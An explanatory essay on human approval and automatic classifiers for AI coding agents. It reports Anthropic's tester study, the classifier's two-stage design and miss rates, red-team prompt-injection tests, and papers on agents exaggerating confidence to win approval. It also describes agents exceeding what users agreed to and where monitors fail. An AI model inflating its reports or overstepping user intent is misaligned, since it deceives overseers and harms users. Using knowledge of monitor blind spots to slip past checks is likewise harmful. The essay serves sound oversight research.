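Anthropic tested users' attention more directly in a study of 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew that researchers were evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automatic classifier, a program that decides whether to allow each action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

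The testers added almost nothing to the classifier. They stopped only 6 commands that it would have allowed, while it blocked 800 that they approved. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers also became less careful during a session. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate did not change.

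A user may have good reason not to read the requests. Suppose 1 command in 10,000 is dangerous and reading one carefully takes ten seconds. The user would then spend about 28 hours reading for each dangerous command, and would still have to recognise it. Approving everything is better unless the harm would be worse than losing 28 hours of work. The testers had even less reason to read carefully because the projects were not their own, so real users may do better than 13.6%.

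Anthropic also had an AI model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in automatic mode. This supports the experiment, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how common such harm is overall. Anthropic sells the product and ran the comparison itself.

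Software makes it easy to carry out every announced check, but it can also make the checks easy to switch off. Many users had already given up reviewing, so their realistic alternative to an automatic check was no check at all. By June 2026, 48% of active users of the command-line version had written rules that allowed almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skipped permission checks.

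Experienced users may oversee an agent by interrupting it instead of approving each action. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users let Claude Code act automatically more often than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. They may have learned when to watch and when approval requests were uninformative. But users who expect to need fewer approvals may also be more likely to keep using the product, so the difference doesn't necessarily show that individual users learn.

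### How the automatic check works

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes or no answer and leans towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines the same information again, this time with step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested it on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents, 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

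| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Artificial data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Fast filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the needless blocks but lets through more overeager actions. Whether this is a good trade depends on how common and how harmful overeager actions are. With 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overeager ones, the second stage prevents 810 needless blocks and misses about one more overeager action. The fast filter alone would be better only if a missed action did more harm than about 780 needless blocks. That may be true on a bank's payment system, but probably not in a student's project folder.

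The 17% is also uncertain because it represents about 9 cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, a request to "clean up" a proposed change does not clearly permit the agent to overwrite the project's history. The 89% in the experiment came from clearly dangerous commands, so it is weak evidence about cases where it is hard to tell what the user meant.

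The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it opens. This keeps the agent's explanations, and any instructions hidden in those files or pages, from misleading the classifier. It also means the classifier sometimes lacks relevant facts, such as where the agent found the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

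When the classifier blocks an action, Claude Code looks for a safer way to continue or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, it returns to manual approval, or stops if no user is available. Returning to manual approval is a form of escalation, but repeated blocks trigger it even if the agent has no doubts.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the system by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and its miss rate across all of them fell from 12% to 7%. Among the attacks Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, so the improvement extended to attacks Anthropic had not seen.

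In another test, the company Trajectory Labs tried 72 ways of hijacking an agent with hidden instructions, ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in automatic mode. Counting only the 72 different attacks, because repeats of the same attack are not independent, the rule of thumb from the section on sampling puts the success rate below about 4%. If all 720 attempts were independent, the limit would be about 0.4%. Without the classifier, the attacks still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so the test is better evidence about the models than about the classifier.

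Automatic mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans on 14 August 2026. In October, the company announced that it would also make the mode the default in most of its other Claude apps on those plans. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems (those that serve real customers) themselves. It also concedes that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully.

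### When to believe an agent's doubts

The classifier does not depend on the agent's opinion of its own work, unlike many other designs, which ask an agent how confident it is and send the decision to a person if the answer is too low. In the purchasing case, the officer wanted to escalate because it got him larger orders. An AI agent may have an incentive to avoid escalating if its training rewards it for finishing tasks without help.

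Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, work out when such an agent exaggerates its confidence. Let p be the true chance that an action will succeed, r the chance that the agent reports, and t the lowest report that the principal approves. Training penalises the agent by (r − p)² for an inaccurate report, and approval is worth k to it on the same scale. An agent whose true chance is below t can report it honestly and lose the approval, or report t and pay the penalty. It exaggerates when

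k > (t − p)².

Suppose k is 0.01 and the manager approves orders when the agent reports at least 90% confidence. The agent then reports 90% whenever its true chance is between 80% and 90%. Below 80%, it reports truthfully because it would lose more by exaggerating than it would gain from approval.

If she knows k, she can allow for the exaggeration. To approve only orders with at least an 80% chance of success, she should set the threshold at 90%, which is √k higher. The reports will still be inflated, but her decisions will be right. This method fails when she needs a very high standard. For at least a 95% chance of success, she would need a threshold of 105%, which no report can reach. Even if she approved only reports of 100%, the agent would report 100% whenever the true chance was above 90%. The agent's reports are therefore least useful for the decisions where a mistake would do the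 most harm.

She also needs to check many outcomes to detect the exaggeration. About 600 are enough to tell with 95% reliability whether reports are 10 percentage points too high, and about 2,400 are enough for 5 points.

The paper's trilemma is that if some of the most useful actions fall below the approval threshold, an agent cannot always choose the most useful action while also reporting its confidence accurately and acting without help. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since an honest report of a low chance of success leads to a refusal. The condition under which an agent exaggerates is more informative because it shows how to get honest reports.

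The simplest way to get an unbiased estimate of the agent's chance of success is to use a separate model that gains nothing from approval because its developers reward it only for accuracy. This model needs as much information about the case as the agent has, however, and small errors near the approval threshold can let bad actions through. Alternatively, an enforced rule can require the agent to pass difficult tasks to a more capable person or system. Lovén and colleagues assume this enforcement and do not derive it from the agent's incentives. A manager has the same problem with an ambitious employee who hides his doubts. She can't remove his ambition, but a developer can choose what to reward.

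Lovén and colleagues tested the mechanism on a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B, with 100 questions in arithmetic, general knowledge and programming. The model produced up to 32 answers to each question, and a selection rule picked one. When the rule rewarded only accurate confidence, choosing among 32 answers halved the average squared error in confidence compared with taking a single answer. When the rule also gave a large bonus for clearing the approval threshold, the error was 41% higher than without the bonus. On difficult questions, the chosen answers clustered just above the threshold.

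The same happened with two other model families. But the researchers built the bonus into the selection rule, used the correct answers to apply it, and measured confidence from the probabilities the model gave to its words. The experiment shows that selection can favour exaggeration, but it doesn't measure how often deployed agents exaggerate.

### Spending a limited review budget

An agent can also be honest and wrong about its own ability, so the manager needs ways to allocate checks that don't depend on its opinion. *Minimal Oversight* does this with a record of how often the agent succeeds at each kind of task before anyone corrects its work. It calls this success rate σ, and it lets α be the share of each kind of task that the principal hands over under oversight. The principal chooses α to minimise the total of

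α² / √(σ(1 − σ))

across all kinds of task, while keeping the total of ασ high enough to meet a quality target. Squaring α makes each further increase in delegation more expensive to oversee. The square root comes from Fisher information, a statistical measure of how sharply results distinguish one success rate from another. The solution is

α* = (λ/2)σ√(σ(1 − σ)),

up to whatever maximum she allows, where λ is a number that makes the plan just meet the target.

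The formula assigns the most work to tasks with a 75% success rate. It assigns less to tasks the agent does badly, which is sensible, but also to tasks the agent does almost perfectly. Tasks with a 99% success rate get less than a third as much delegated work as those with a 75% rate. The paper attributes this to review rarely finding errors in very reliable work. That is a good reason to review such work less but a poor one to delegate less of it, so a manager should be cautious about using the formula to decide what an agent may do.

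The paper's calculation of how much review is needed is easier to apply. If checks catch a share c of the mistakes in the work that somebody reviews, the share to review is at least

(target − σ) / [(1 − σ)c].

Suppose an AI agent gets 90% of orders right and the company needs 97%. If checks caught 89% of the agent's mistakes, as the classifier did with dangerous commands, the company would have to check 79% of orders. If they caught 13.6%, as the human testers did while paying little attention, checking every order would raise the share of correct orders only to 91.4%.

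Correction can also hide how well the agent works. If the agent is right two-thirds of the time and a reviewer corrects 70% of its mistakes, the finished work is right 90% of the time. A manager who sees only the finished work may decide that the agent no longer needs a reviewer. *Minimal Oversight* recommends recording results both before and after correction, and basing the agent's freedom on the results before correction.

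The paper's tests are mostly simulations built on its own assumptions, plus a reconstructed software project with 2,400 items. The formula for the highest quality a chain of agents can reach matched the simulations to within 0.002. Sending uncertain items to the right reviewers raised the agents' uncorrected success rate from 54.5% to 57.9%. These results check the mathematics, but they don't show that the method beats simpler ways of allocating reviews in a real company.

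### Pricing escalation from a company's records

Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, use real purchasing records. Their data cover 251,734 purchases by a multinational company, with about 1.6 million recorded steps, such as creating an order, receiving goods and paying an invoice. They propose that an AI agent should escalate a step if any of these conditions holds:

N(s) < τ, or H(s) > h₀, or w(s) > w₀.

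Here s describes the situation, N(s) is how often it appears in the records, H(s) measures how unpredictable the next step is, and w(s) is a score from 0 to 1 for the money involved. H is measured in bits, so it is 1 if two next steps are equally likely and 2 if four are. The manager chooses the limits τ, h₀ and w₀. Because the rule uses the records, it can catch an unfamiliar case that the agent is wrongly confident about.

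If an automatic step costs c<sub>A</sub> and a human decision costs c<sub>H</sub>, the expected cost of a purchase is

c<sub>A</sub> × (number of steps) + (c<sub>H</sub> − c<sub>A</sub>) × (number of escalated steps).

The company can then add a penalty for each mistake the agent makes without escalating.

Pal and Bhattacharya tested this with a simple simulated agent that always takes the most common next step. It learned from the earliest 80% of purchases and handled the rest. They varied how much unpredictability they allowed, while keeping two requirements fixed: at least 50 earlier examples of a situation and a money score of at most 0.6.

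| Unpredictability allowed (bits) | Human decisions per purchase | Purchases with no unescalated mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3.02 | 55.6% |
| 2.0 | 2.26 | 49.6% |
| 2.25 | 1.90 | 45.2% |

These figures show how much a spoiled purchase must cost to justify more escalation. Moving from the strictest limit to the middle one saves 0.76 human decisions per purchase but spoils another 6% of purchases. The strictest of the three limits is therefore best if a spoiled purchase costs more than about 13 times the extra cost of a human decision. The middle one is best between 8 and 13 times, and the loosest is best below 8.

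The test also shows how quickly small risks add up over a long task. With the middle limit, the agent got 64% of its unescalated steps right. 42% of purchases never triggered an escalation, but only 16% of all purchases had neither an escalation nor a mismatch at any step.

In this test, a step counts as correct if it matches what happened next in the records, so the agent gets credit for repeating a mistake or a corrupt decision but not for making a better choice. A modern AI agent would probably do better because, unlike the agent tested, it could read an invoice or ask a supplier a question. The company would have to measure the error rates again for the agent it planned to use, but it could keep the method of pricing escalation.

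### How much human approval is still worth having

Few people who have studied the problem want a person to approve every action. The EU's AI Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override or stop them, but it does not require them to approve each step. Developers and governments often propose requiring approval for actions that are irreversible, unusual or damaging if they go wrong, and relaxing the requirement as an agent proves reliable.

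Passi and Singh also want deliberate stopping points, but they are more doubtful that a good record justifies less oversight. They point out that reliable agents can be harder to oversee, because people grow complacent and mistakes become harder to notice. They also argue that an approval button is of little use to people who don't know what the agent can do, can't see what it has done or can't change its course, and that these people mostly take the blame when something goes wrong.

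Suppose an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 0.5%, and its reviewers grow so complacent that they catch 5% of errors instead of 50%. The share of actions with an uncaught error still falls, from 2.5% to about 0.48%. The company is better off with the more reliable agent, as supporters of relaxed approval would expect. But its reviewers now catch only one error per 4,000 actions, so keeping them as the main safeguard would be a mistake.

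Passi and Singh want developers to let users trace each part of a result back to the steps that produced it, and to show the information that matters for the task rather than everything the agent did. They want companies to secure access to the agent's records before adopting it, and to give named people the time, training and authority to stop the agent.

Asking for approval less often should help people pay attention, but Anthropic's experiment suggests this will not be enough. Even early in a session, when they had seen few requests, the testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands.
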